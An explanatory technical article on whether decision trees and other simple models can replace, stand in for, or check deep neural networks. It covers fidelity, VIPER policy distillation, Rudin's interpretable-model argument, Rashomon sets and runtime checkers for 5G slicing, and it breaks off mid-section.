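# Can Decision Trees and Other Simple Models Verify Deep Networks? Expressiveness, Fidelity and Transfer

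## Simple models, deep models and three ways to use one to verify the other

A deep neural network is a computer model that learns a task, such as recognising images, playing games or allocating capacity in phone systems, by adjusting a large number of numerical weights to fit examples. Engineers who want to rely on a network have to verify that it behaves as it should. This is hard because the individual weights rarely have meanings that a person could review. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tried using a second model, most often a decision tree, that is simple enough to read or analyse. They disagree about whether such a simple model can capture enough of what a network computes to help verify it, and the answer depends a good deal on how they use the simple model.

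### Four kinds of model

One example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which receives two input quantities, called features: the distance to the nearest obstacle and the car's speed. It outputs either "brake" or "do not brake".

A decision tree reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, usually each on one feature. A tree for the brake might first test whether the obstacle is closer than 30 metres. If not, the car does not brake. If so, a second test checks whether the speed is above 20 km/h, and the car brakes only if it is. The end points that hold the answers are called leaves, and this tree has three. Its depth, the largest number of tests on any path, is two. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) treats each leaf as a box in the space of inputs. Here the boxes are rectangles on a chart of distance against speed, and the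 output is constant inside each one.

A tree ensemble combines many trees by vote or by addition. In a random forest, a hundred trees might each learn slightly different thresholds from different samples of driving records, and the car brakes if most of them vote to brake. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier trees, and the model sums the trees' outputs. XGBoost is a popular implementation. A person can read one small tree, but reading an ensemble means working out how hundreds of sets of boxes overlap, so an ensemble is a simple model only in a looser sense.

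An additive model sums one function per feature. For the brake, a close obstacle might add two points and a high speed two more, and the car brakes when the total exceeds three. A reader can plot each function to see what its feature contributes.

A deep network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A brake network would take in distance and speed, pass them through one or more hidden layers and output a score for braking. Even tiny networks are hard to read. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* trains one with two hidden units on the rule "if x then y else z", where all three are true-or-false values. The trained network's output is within 1% of the right value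 in the worst case, but its weights are numbers such as 2.47 and −2.74, and the chapter describes why they work as difficult to explain. A decision tree for the same rule tests x, then either y or z.

### Feature interactions and the exclusive-or

In the brake example, speed matters only when the obstacle is near. This is a feature interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives "not good" as an example from text, since the negative meaning comes from the two words together. Formally, a function of two features contains an interaction if it cannot be written as a function of the first plus a function of the second. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved.

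The cleanest case is the exclusive-or of two bits, which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. Suppose an additive model could compute it:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$$

The outputs for the two matching inputs, (0,0) and (1,1), sum to $2c+g_1(0)+g_1(1)+g_2(0)+g_2(1)$. The outputs for the two differing inputs, (0,1) and (1,0), sum to the same expression. But for exclusive-or, the first sum must be 0 and the second must be 2, so no choice of $g_1$ and $g_2$ can represent it.

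Adding a threshold $t$ leads to the same contradiction. If the score must exceed $t$ on both differing inputs and be at most $t$ on both matching ones, then the scores of the differing inputs total more than $2t$ and those of the matching inputs total at most $2t$, so the two totals cannot be equal.

A tree with four leaves computes the function. It tests the first bit, then the second bit on each branch, and its leaves hold 0, 1, 1 and 0. No smaller tree works, because a leaf reached after only one test would give the same answer to two inputs that need different ones. A network with two hidden ReLU units also computes the function. One unit computes $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, the other computes $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$, and the output is their sum.

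A learning program may not find a suitable tree even when one exists. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* documentation notes that finding an optimal tree is computationally intractable in general (NP-complete), so practical programs greedily pick the test that looks best at each step. On exclusive-or, with all four inputs equally common, neither possible first test looks useful, because each leaves both branches with as many ones as zeros.

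Why did the additive brake model get by, then, if braking involves an interaction? Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, supply the answer by splitting functions into single-feature effects and a remainder that no single feature accounts for. Write $X$ for exclusive-or, coded as +1 when the bits differ and −1 when they match. Then

$$x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 = 0.25+0.5(x_1-0.5)+0.5(x_2-0.5)-0.25X$$

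and OR has the same single-feature terms, with a constant of 0.75 and $+0.25X$ at the end. The brake rule is an AND (near and fast), and its single-feature effects are strong enough for a cut-off to separate the cases correctly. Exclusive-or has no single-feature effects at all, so an additive model has nothing to work with.

Designers can add functions of two features at a time, which lets the model represent two-bit exclusive-or. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes such extensions, including the tree-based explainable boosting machine. But the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the order of the interactions, which is why designers commonly stop at pairs, according to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025). Trees can represent interactions of any order, but they may need to be large to do so, as with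 parity, the many-bit version of exclusive-or.

### Accuracy, return and fidelity

People compare a simple model with a network using three measures, and a model can score well on one and badly on another. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) defined two of them for classification. Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the tree gives the same answer as the network it imitates, whether or not that answer is right. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) uses the same definition of fidelity.

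The remaining measure, return, is used in control. A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to actions. A tree can serve as a policy if its tests apply to the observed state and its leaves hold actions. The return of a policy is the total reward the agent receives per episode when following it.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which the policy with higher fidelity gets a much lower return. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. Under the best policy, it walks left and, just before the end, turns down to collect a prize. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy at every step except the turn, but misses the prize. A policy that always goes right differs from the best policy nearly everywhere, but reaches a different prize worth almost as much. The table compares a 30-step version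 of this corridor with two of the trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from trained networks.

| Simple model | Fidelity | Result of the original | Result of the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease tree (Craven and Shavlik) | 94.1% | 84.5% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |
| DNA-promoter tree (Craven and Shavlik) | 85.7% | 90.6% accuracy | 87.6% accuracy |
| "Always left" (Bastani and colleagues) | 96.7% | return of 30 | return of 0 |
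| "Always right" (Bastani and colleagues) | 3.3% | return of 30 | return above 29 |

The heart-disease tree closely copies a mediocre network, including most of its mistakes. The promoter tree copies its network less closely but is right more often than the heart-disease tree. It disagrees with its network on 14.3% of DNA sequences. Each sequence either is or is not a promoter (a stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), so one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree. The figures imply that the tree is right in roughly two out of five disagreements, yet those cases still lower its fidelity.

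### Proof and testing

Craven and Shavlik measured the accuracy and fidelity of their trees on test examples. Formal verification instead requires a proof that a stated property holds for every input, or every start state, in a given set.

For the three-leaf brake tree, take the property "the car brakes whenever the obstacle is closer than 10 metres and the speed is above 50 km/h". One "do not brake" leaf covers only distances of 30 metres or more, and the other covers only speeds of 20 km/h or less. Neither box contains an input where the property requires braking, so the property holds. Two comparisons are enough to prove this for infinitely many inputs. If the tree's speed threshold were 60 km/h, the check would find an input such as 5 metres and 55 km/h, where the car fails to brake. An input or start state for which the property fails is called a counterexample.

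Larger models need a proof tool, which is software for formal verification. An SMT solver, for example, searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The engineer encodes the model together with the *negation* of the property, and if the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds. A reachability analyser, another type of proof tool, computes a region guaranteed to contain every output or state the system can reach. Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, count both among the effective methods but warn that they scale poorly.

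Testing takes less work than proof but gives a weaker guarantee. If a fault affects one input in ten thousand, a thousand random tests will miss it about nine times out of ten. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues' 31-node tree played perfectly in simulation, but the SMT solver Z3 then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball.

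A proof covers only the stated property on the stated set, and for a policy it also relies on a model of how the world responds to each action. If the distance sensor misreads, the car may crash even though the proof about the brake tree is valid.

### Three jobs for a simple model

The most direct use is to replace the network. Engineers train a network because networks learn well, then train a tree to imitate it (distillation), deploy the tree and discard the network. VIPER, a method from Bastani and colleagues, produces tree policies for this purpose. Any proof about the tree is then a proof about the deployed system. The tree needs to be accurate or, if it is a policy, to achieve high return. Fidelity to the network matters only as a means to that end, and can be a poor means, as the corridor example shows.

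A simple model can also serve as a stand-in, which engineers analyse while the network stays in service. Hall (2018), *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, describes running the network on a dataset, recording its outputs and fitting a tree to them. Hall cautions that there are few theoretical guarantees that such a tree truly represents the model, and recommends measuring its error. A low average error may be good enough for explaining the network, but not for transferring a proof from the tree to the network, because the two can still disagree on individual inputs. With a fidelity of 99.9%, the 0.1% of inputs on which they disagree could all involve near obstacles at high speed.

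The job demands worst-case agreement, and Wei and colleagues give this a usable form. For a model $f$, a reference model $f_0$ and a set of inputs $C$, they define the maximum deviation as

$$\max_{x\in C} D(f(x),f_0(x))$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The set should include improbable inputs that remain possible, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. Suppose a proof tool shows that a stand-in never commands a steering angle above 8 degrees anywhere in $C$, and that the maximum deviation from the network is 1 degree. The network then never exceeds 9 degrees in $C$. An *average* deviation of 1 degree would support no such conclusion. If the outputs are plain yes-or-no answers there is no margin to spend, and the two models must agree on every input that the property covers.

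Wei and colleagues compute the maximum deviation between two trees exactly by comparing each pair of leaves whose boxes overlap. They also have an exact method for additive models, and they obtain upper and lower bounds for tree ensembles. They leave methods tailored to neural networks to future work, although using a simple model as a stand-in for a network requires comparing the two.

In the third use, the network still makes the decisions, and a simple model acts as a checker, flagging outputs that look wrong without proving anything. Soundrarajan and colleagues built a checker from decision trees for a network that allocates 5G capacity. A checker's reliability depends on both the share of errors it catches and the share of correct outputs it flags by mistake. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a checker catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the correct outputs.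 It raises 585 alarms, of which 495 are false. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers, since an emergency stop on a motorway is more serious than a brief slowdown.

A stand-in needs high fidelity to the network, but high fidelity can make a checker useless. If the checker works by comparing its own answer with the network's, a perfect copy would never flag anything, because the two answers would always match. The checker has to be right in the cases where the network is wrong.

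Researchers disagree about how far these uses can go. Some hold that a small tree can replace the network. Others would keep the network and think a simple checker beside it is enough. Critics of both views say the network itself must be verified. The dispute turns on five questions: how large a tree must be to reproduce what a network computes, how much accuracy is lost when a simple model replaces the network, whether a proof about the tree holds for the network, whether trees are actually easier to verify than networks as problems grow, and whether a simple checker still works on a new task or in a new field.

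## The view that a small tree can replace the network

Engineers who replace a network with a decision tree only have to verify the tree. This requires a small tree that does the job about as well as the network, and a training procedure that can find it. People who think both requirements are often met cite quite different evidence: experiments with shallow networks, the statistics of medical and criminal-justice data, and VIPER, which turns control networks into trees.

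### Easier to train, or able to represent more?

Bastani and colleagues, who built VIPER, start from the premise that deep networks do well because they are better regularised (less prone to fitting chance patterns in the training data) and therefore easier to train, rather than because they can represent functions that simpler models cannot. They take this premise from *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013). On this view, a simpler model could represent the same function as a deep network, and a trained network can be used to help train it. If simpler models could not represent these functions, there would be little point in trying to replace deep networks with them.

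The evidence comes mainly from TIMIT, a set of speech recordings in which the task is to identify individual sounds. Ba and Caruana trained a network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units on the original labels, and it got 23.1% of the sounds wrong. A network with three hidden layers and about the same number of weights got 21.9% wrong. They then trained another single-layer network of 8,000 units to reproduce the combined scores of nine deep networks on the same recordings, without using the original labels. Its error was 21.6%, slightly lower than the three-layer network's. With 400,000 hidden units, the error was 20.0%, close to the best single deep network's 19.5% but higher than the 18.5% of the nine deep networks combined.

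A teacher's scores work better than the true labels because a label identifies only the right answer, while the scores also show which other sounds were near misses. The teachers may also correct some labelling errors. Ba and Caruana concluded that shallow networks were limited mostly by the training procedures. If a shallow network can mimic a deep one with no more weights, the function the deep network learned does not require depth.

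This does not directly support a claim about trees, because Ba and Caruana's simple models were very wide networks. Each hidden unit in those networks combines many inputs, whereas a test in an ordinary decision tree uses one feature. Bastani and colleagues point out that trees can in principle represent very complex policies because they are nonparametric, meaning that they can grow as large as the data require. That is true, but it doesn't show that a *small* tree is enough.

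Results on images also count against the premise. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ba and Caruana had to give the shallow model one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Its error rate was still 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for its teachers. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), including Caruana, repeated the experiment with better teachers, a careful search over training settings, and a fixed limit on the number of weights. Their paper is titled *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, and their answer is "Yes, they do." Their teachers classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. The best student with one hidden layer and no convolution reached 70.2%, a student with one convolutional layer 87.7%, and a student with four 92.6%. These students had up to 31.6 million weights. A student with two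 convolutional layers and a million weights reached 87.9%, slightly better than the student with one convolutional layer and about thirty times as many weights.

So the premise holds up fairly well for speech, where people had already designed the input features, but fails for raw pixels. The choice of inputs therefore matters when replacing a network with a tree.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

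Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would prefer not to deploy the network at all for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the usual practice of using a complicated model to make the decisions and fitting a simple one to explain it. If the simple model agreed with the complicated one everywhere, nobody would need the complicated one. If it agrees on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the complicated model on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

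A simple model can also predict another model's outputs while misrepresenting how that model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She recommends having the simple model make the decision itself, so that its explanation is necessarily faithful.

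That remedy is attractive only if it sacrifices little accuracy, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". She argues that for structured data with meaningful features, deep networks and large tree ensembles often do no better than short rule lists or logistic regression. Her best-known example is a list of three rules produced by the program CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

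Rudin therefore proposes a policy against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is.

The COMPAS comparison is poor evidence about deep networks because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her work on predicting failures in the New York City power grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%, but readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions by more than switching algorithms did. Rudin reported in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her experience is broad, but it is one researcher's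 and comes mostly from tabular data. She grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models too.

Rudin also thinks that trees have an undeserved reputation for inaccuracy. Most comparisons use CART, a program from 1984 that picks one test at a time and never reconsiders. Such programs, she says, might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. She would rather have a program search for the model $f$ that minimises

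$$\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and size can be the number of leaves. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra leaf has to pay for itself by cutting the training error by at least one percentage point.

### Many good models for one dataset

Why should a simple model be able to keep up? Rudin and her collaborators have developed an answer around what they call Rashomon sets. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes, and the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models $F$ as

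$$\{f\in F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\hat L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the training data (for example, its error rate), $\hat f$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is a small tolerance such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class in this set.

The basic idea is that if good models are plentiful, and simple models lie scattered among the complex ones, then some simple model is probably good. In the easiest case to calculate, the simple models are a random sample of $m$ models from the full class. If a fraction $r$ of a very large class is good, the chance that the sample contains at least one good model is about

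$$1-(1-r)^m$$

With $r=1\%$ and $m=500$, this is over 99%. Semenova and colleagues admit that the sampling assumption is artificial. In a more realistic version, they assume that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that the loss changes smoothly between neighbouring models.

The argument has to rely mostly on the realistic version, because real Rashomon ratios are tiny. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even large Rashomon sets make up only about $10^{-37}$ per cent of the space of models. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models to be 99% sure of including a good one. We also can't directly confirm that a good simple model exists without finding it, since the strongest guarantee depends on how models perform on the whole population. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect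 sign. When several very different learning methods get similar scores on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain where the many good models come from. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, its error on a random case (0 or 1) has variance $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the error rate to 26% and the variance to about 0.19. Higher variance makes results on the training data a poorer guide to results on new data. Analysts notice this during validation and switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. Good models make up a larger fraction of that simpler class. The group proved this last step for trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 19 datasets.

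The argument depends on noise in the data, and Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, acknowledges that this limits its scope. Whether a released prisoner is rearrested depends partly on chance, so no model can predict it perfectly, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language, which she classes as non-noisy problems, but says they have made no progress on many noisy ones. *Falling Trees* (2026) likewise describes the existence proofs as results about noisy tabular data.

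This makes it hard to defend distillation using Rashomon sets. A tree distilled from a network learns from the network's outputs, and a deterministic network adds no label noise. The theory gives a reason to train a simple model on the original data instead of using a network, but much less reason to expect that a small tree can reproduce a trained network.

Control offers a loose parallel, because a task often allows several good policies and a tree only has to match one of them. But the theory is new. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) say they are the first to extend the effect to such tasks. They looked for policies that behave identically while relying on different features, but every policy they trained was a neural network, so their experiments don't show whether a good simple policy exists.

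Finding the good trees has become much more practical, at least on tabular data. PRAXIS, a program from Heile and colleagues, recovers nearly all the near-optimal small trees for a dataset and runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. A user can then filter the trees by a second criterion. Heile and colleagues mention fairness and causal hypotheses, and an engineer could presumably keep only the trees that satisfy a safety property.

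The choice of tree matters because trees with nearly equal accuracy can make very different predictions for individual cases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that the more than two million small trees in one Rashomon set gave conflicting predictions for about 52% of the data points. A proof about one of those trees may not hold for the others. Readable models can also be vulnerable to attack. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that short rule lists are easy to attack. If every rule tests a single condition, changing just one yes-or-no feature per input may be enough to do serious damage. An operator with a varied set of good models can switch to another after an attack, but disclosing more of them also reveals more about the training data.

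### How VIPER trains a tree

Bastani and colleagues work on control, where copying a network has an extra complication. Suppose an engineer records a network playing a game and fits a tree to the recording. The tree will make small mistakes, the mistakes will lead it into states that the network never visited, and the tree has no examples of what to do there. An earlier method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), deals with this by letting the learner act and asking the teacher what it would have done in each state the learner reached. VIPER builds on DAgger and runs as follows:

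1. Let the current policy play several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round the network plays, and in later rounds the most recent tree does.
2. Look up the network's action for each recorded state, and add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a fresh training set from the whole collection, choosing states more often when a wrong action there would be costly.
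4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
5. After the last round, compare all the trees and keep the best one.

For Atari Pong, the group ran 80 rounds with 10 recorded episodes in each. The costliness in step 3 is

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the network from then on, and $V^*(s)$ is the same quantity if the network also chooses the current action. When the ball in Pong is far away, moving the paddle up or down makes hardly any difference. The expected rewards might be 20.0 for the best action and 19.9 for the worst, a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, they might be 20 and 18, a weight of 2. VIPER would then draw the second state twenty times as often as the first, and CART would spend its limited number of tests on getting it right.

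Standard DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, which amounts to maximising fidelity, and the corridor example showed that fidelity can be very misleading. Bastani and colleagues instead measure a policy's loss at each step as the reward it gives up by taking action $\pi(s)$, which is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))$. They prove that these losses, summed over an episode, equal the policy's total shortfall in return. In the 30-step corridor, "always left" has an average loss of 1 per step and "always right" has less than 1/30, so the measure correctly ranks "always right" as the better policy.

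The theory also explains why a few mistakes can matter so much. If one wrong action can lose all later reward, as when a pole falls over, DAgger's bound on the shortfall may grow with the square of the episode's length. The weighted method's bound grows only in proportion to the length, provided the policy is accurate in the critical states.

That guarantee belongs to Q-DAgger, an idealised method that requires a convex loss function. Trees don't have one, so VIPER is a heuristic that borrows Q-DAgger's weights. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Bastani and colleagues' paper asked for a discussion of how this affects the theoretical result. The weights are also approximate, because every wrong action in a state gets the weight of the worst one. Some training methods produce a network that outputs action probabilities but no $Q^*$, and VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probabilities instead.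 In that case, the weight depends on the probability the network assigns to its least likely action, which reflects the network's confidence and may not track the reward at stake.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists VIPER among 17 works that distil a policy into a decision tree.

### How well the trees played

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Return of the tree | Return of the network | What Bastani and colleagues proved about the tree |
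|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Action stays the same near five chosen states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for 10 steps, with simplified physics |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No proof reported |

In the first three tasks, the tree and the network both got the highest possible score. The node counts include leaves.

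With the weighting, a much smaller tree can reach the same score. To score 20 in Atari Pong, DAgger needed a tree of 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed one of 127. For a perfect 21, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. Going from 20 to 21 required a VIPER tree about six times as large.

The two extremes of the table are harder to interpret. In cart-pole, a cart has to move to keep a pole upright, and the three-node tree does this with one yes-or-no test and two leaves. A task that one test can solve cannot show that deep networks are replaceable. In half-cheetah, a simulated running robot and the most demanding of the four tasks, the tree needed nearly ten thousand nodes and lost about 4% of the return. The benchmark results for SYMPOL, which trains tree policies directly, cover lost return in more depth.

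Bastani and colleagues and Rudin use the term "simple model" differently. For Rudin, a simple model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Nobody will read a tree with 769 nodes that way, let alone one with 9,757. These trees are simple for a proof tool to handle, because it only requires each leaf to be a box with a known action inside.

VIPER relies on CART, so Rudin's criticism of CART suggests that the trees could be smaller. These results don't show how small the best Pong tree is, and a better search for it would not be easy. Heile and colleagues cite a count of about $8.4\times10^{18}$ possible trees with just four levels and 20 yes-or-no features, while a 769-node tree has 385 leaves and therefore at least nine levels of tests.

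### What the proofs cover

The toy Pong result is the most complete. The game has one paddle, at the bottom of the screen, and a ball that bounces off the other three sides. A state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen, and its vertical speed never drops below a fixed minimum. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that from any such start the ball returns to the upper half within 40 steps. If it does, the same reasoning applies after each return, so the paddle never misses.

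A tree makes this manageable because the action is constant inside each of its boxes. The ball's motion is also linear between bounces. The researchers could therefore write all 40 steps as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and use the solver Z3 to search for a starting state from which the ball fails to return.

This is how they found the counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillates. After examining it, they worked out two separate repairs: adding one test at the top of the tree to force a safer action in the region where the tree chose poorly, or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved that no counterexample remained with either repair, and each check took under five seconds.

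The network did not fail when Bastani and colleagues tried it from the same start, so distillation had introduced a bug that perfect scores in simulation did not reveal. A critic can fairly say that replacing the network made the system worse until verification led to a fix. But the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network, which had 600 neurons according to their slides, failed from some other start. They understood the tree's fault and fixed it by adding a single node. For someone who needs a guarantee, this is probably the strongest argument for replacement, but it depends on having a proof tool that can handle the whole task, and toy Pong is a very small task.

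For cart-pole, the proof is much narrower. It covers only the first ten steps, and only when all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. It also uses a linear approximation of the cart and pole's motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete the proof.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal from every start in some region. Neither the cart-pole network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, because training had only rewarded them for keeping the pole above a certain height. So they trained another three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf and a classical control method as its teacher. The proof that this tree is stable took 3.9 seconds and covers all starts within 0.03 of the goal, again with approximate physics. This is a useful result about trees, but the tree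 was produced without a deep network.

The researchers could not prove correctness for Atari Pong because they had no mathematical model of how the game responds to the paddle. They instead checked robustness, which requires no such model. Robustness is how far all the features can shift from a given state before the policy might choose a different action. For a tree, the program measures the distance to every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. In the emergency-brake tree, a car travelling at 50 km/h does not brake when it is 35 metres from an obstacle. The nearest braking leaf begins at 30 metres, so the robustness at that state is 5.

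The calculation for the 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states. Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks, on the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it used a much coarser precision.

The timings compare two policies that may play differently. The network that taught the tree reads images of the screen, so the researchers trained a separate network on the tree's features and ran Reluplex on that. Some of the gap may come from the separate network's size or training. The time also depends on tree size, and the same calculation took 36 to 40 seconds per state for DAgger's 7,967-node tree. Five states of one game are also a small sample. VESPA has since provided further checks of VIPER trees.

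In Atari Pong, the tree also replaced only part of the network. The teacher worked from pixels, while the tree received the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, all of which had to be extracted from the images first. (Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional state but list eight quantities.) Working directly from pixels would have been a much harder test for the tree, given how badly shallow models did on raw photographs in Urban and colleagues' experiments.

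Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable. They argue that most proofs about a controller already need a model of its surroundings in terms of positions and speeds, and that such models exist for most real robots, including walking ones. Two of their NeurIPS reviewers were less confident, and one wrote that a full model of the environment will typically not be available in real-world domains. Even where such a model is available, the system still has to measure the positions and speeds. A car that gets them from a camera often uses a deep network to compute them, and a proof about the tree assumes that this network's output is correct.

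## The view that a simple checker beside the network is enough

People who think a checker is enough point out that detecting when a decision doesn't fit the situation is easier than making every decision well, which a tree that replaces the network has to do. But the checker has to give its result before the next decision is due, and proof tools are usually too slow for that.

### Why checking can be easier than deciding

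A fast sorting program can be intricate, but checking that $n$ numbers are in order takes only $n-1$ comparisons of neighbouring pairs. The checker must also confirm that the program has not lost or added any numbers. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck have the sorting program also output each number's original position. A short second program checks that no position appears twice and that each number matches the input number at its reported position. They proved the second program correct, and it works for any sorting method that reports the positions.

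Checking each result can take much less work than proving a program correct for all inputs. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a 1,000-line step in a compiler, the software that translates source code into machine code. Proving that step correct for all inputs took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. In another compiler, programmers spent three person-weeks adding 200 lines to make the same kind of step output a certificate on every run. A certificate is evidence that a separate program can check. The guarantee is narrower because it covers only the runs that happen. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that produce a certificate with each result.

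In control, there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, argues that a checker can instead test whether the system would still be stable after carrying out the command, which is easier. If it would not, the checker rejects the command and a simpler controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

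These examples work because someone can state precisely what counts as wrong. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify machine-learning models when the specification is imprecise or incomplete. Checking is also not always easier than building. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt.

### The time available in a mobile network

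Soundrarajan and colleagues argue for a fast checker in Open RAN, an approach to mobile networks in which operators combine radio equipment and control software from different companies. Some of this software adjusts the mobile network every 10 milliseconds to one second. They focus on agents that are deep networks trained by trial and error. Each decision by such an agent affects its next input, so the computation needed for a formal proof grows exponentially with the number of steps the proof covers.

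In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, Reluplex took at least 12 seconds per state. An agent that decides every 250 milliseconds would make 48 decisions in 12 seconds.

But a proof completed before deployment takes no time in the control loop. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) accordingly places formal verification mainly offline, and monitoring and enforcement close to live control. It also notes that direct verification of neural control policies is less developed than verification of simplified models of their behaviour. Speed is a good reason to monitor live decisions with something other than a proof tool, but it doesn't show that monitoring is enough.

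Another argument for keeping the network is that a tree may perform poorly in its place. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distilled a decision tree from a network that allocates radio resources and ran both on a live 5G testbed. The tree's median reward was 0.38, compared with 0.75 for the network.

### How the slice checker works

A 5G operator can divide its traffic into classes called slices. Soundrarajan and colleagues use three: broadband for high data rates, machine-type for connected devices such as sensors, and low-latency for data that must arrive quickly and reliably. Every 250 milliseconds, an agent decides how many blocks of radio spectrum to give each slice and which of three scheduling rules to use for sharing them among the slice's users.

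The data come from *EXPLORA*, in which Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) ran such agents on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator. One agent is designed to maximise the broadband slice's data rate, and the other to keep the low-latency slice's buffer (the queue of data waiting to be sent) as short as possible, because a long queue causes delay.

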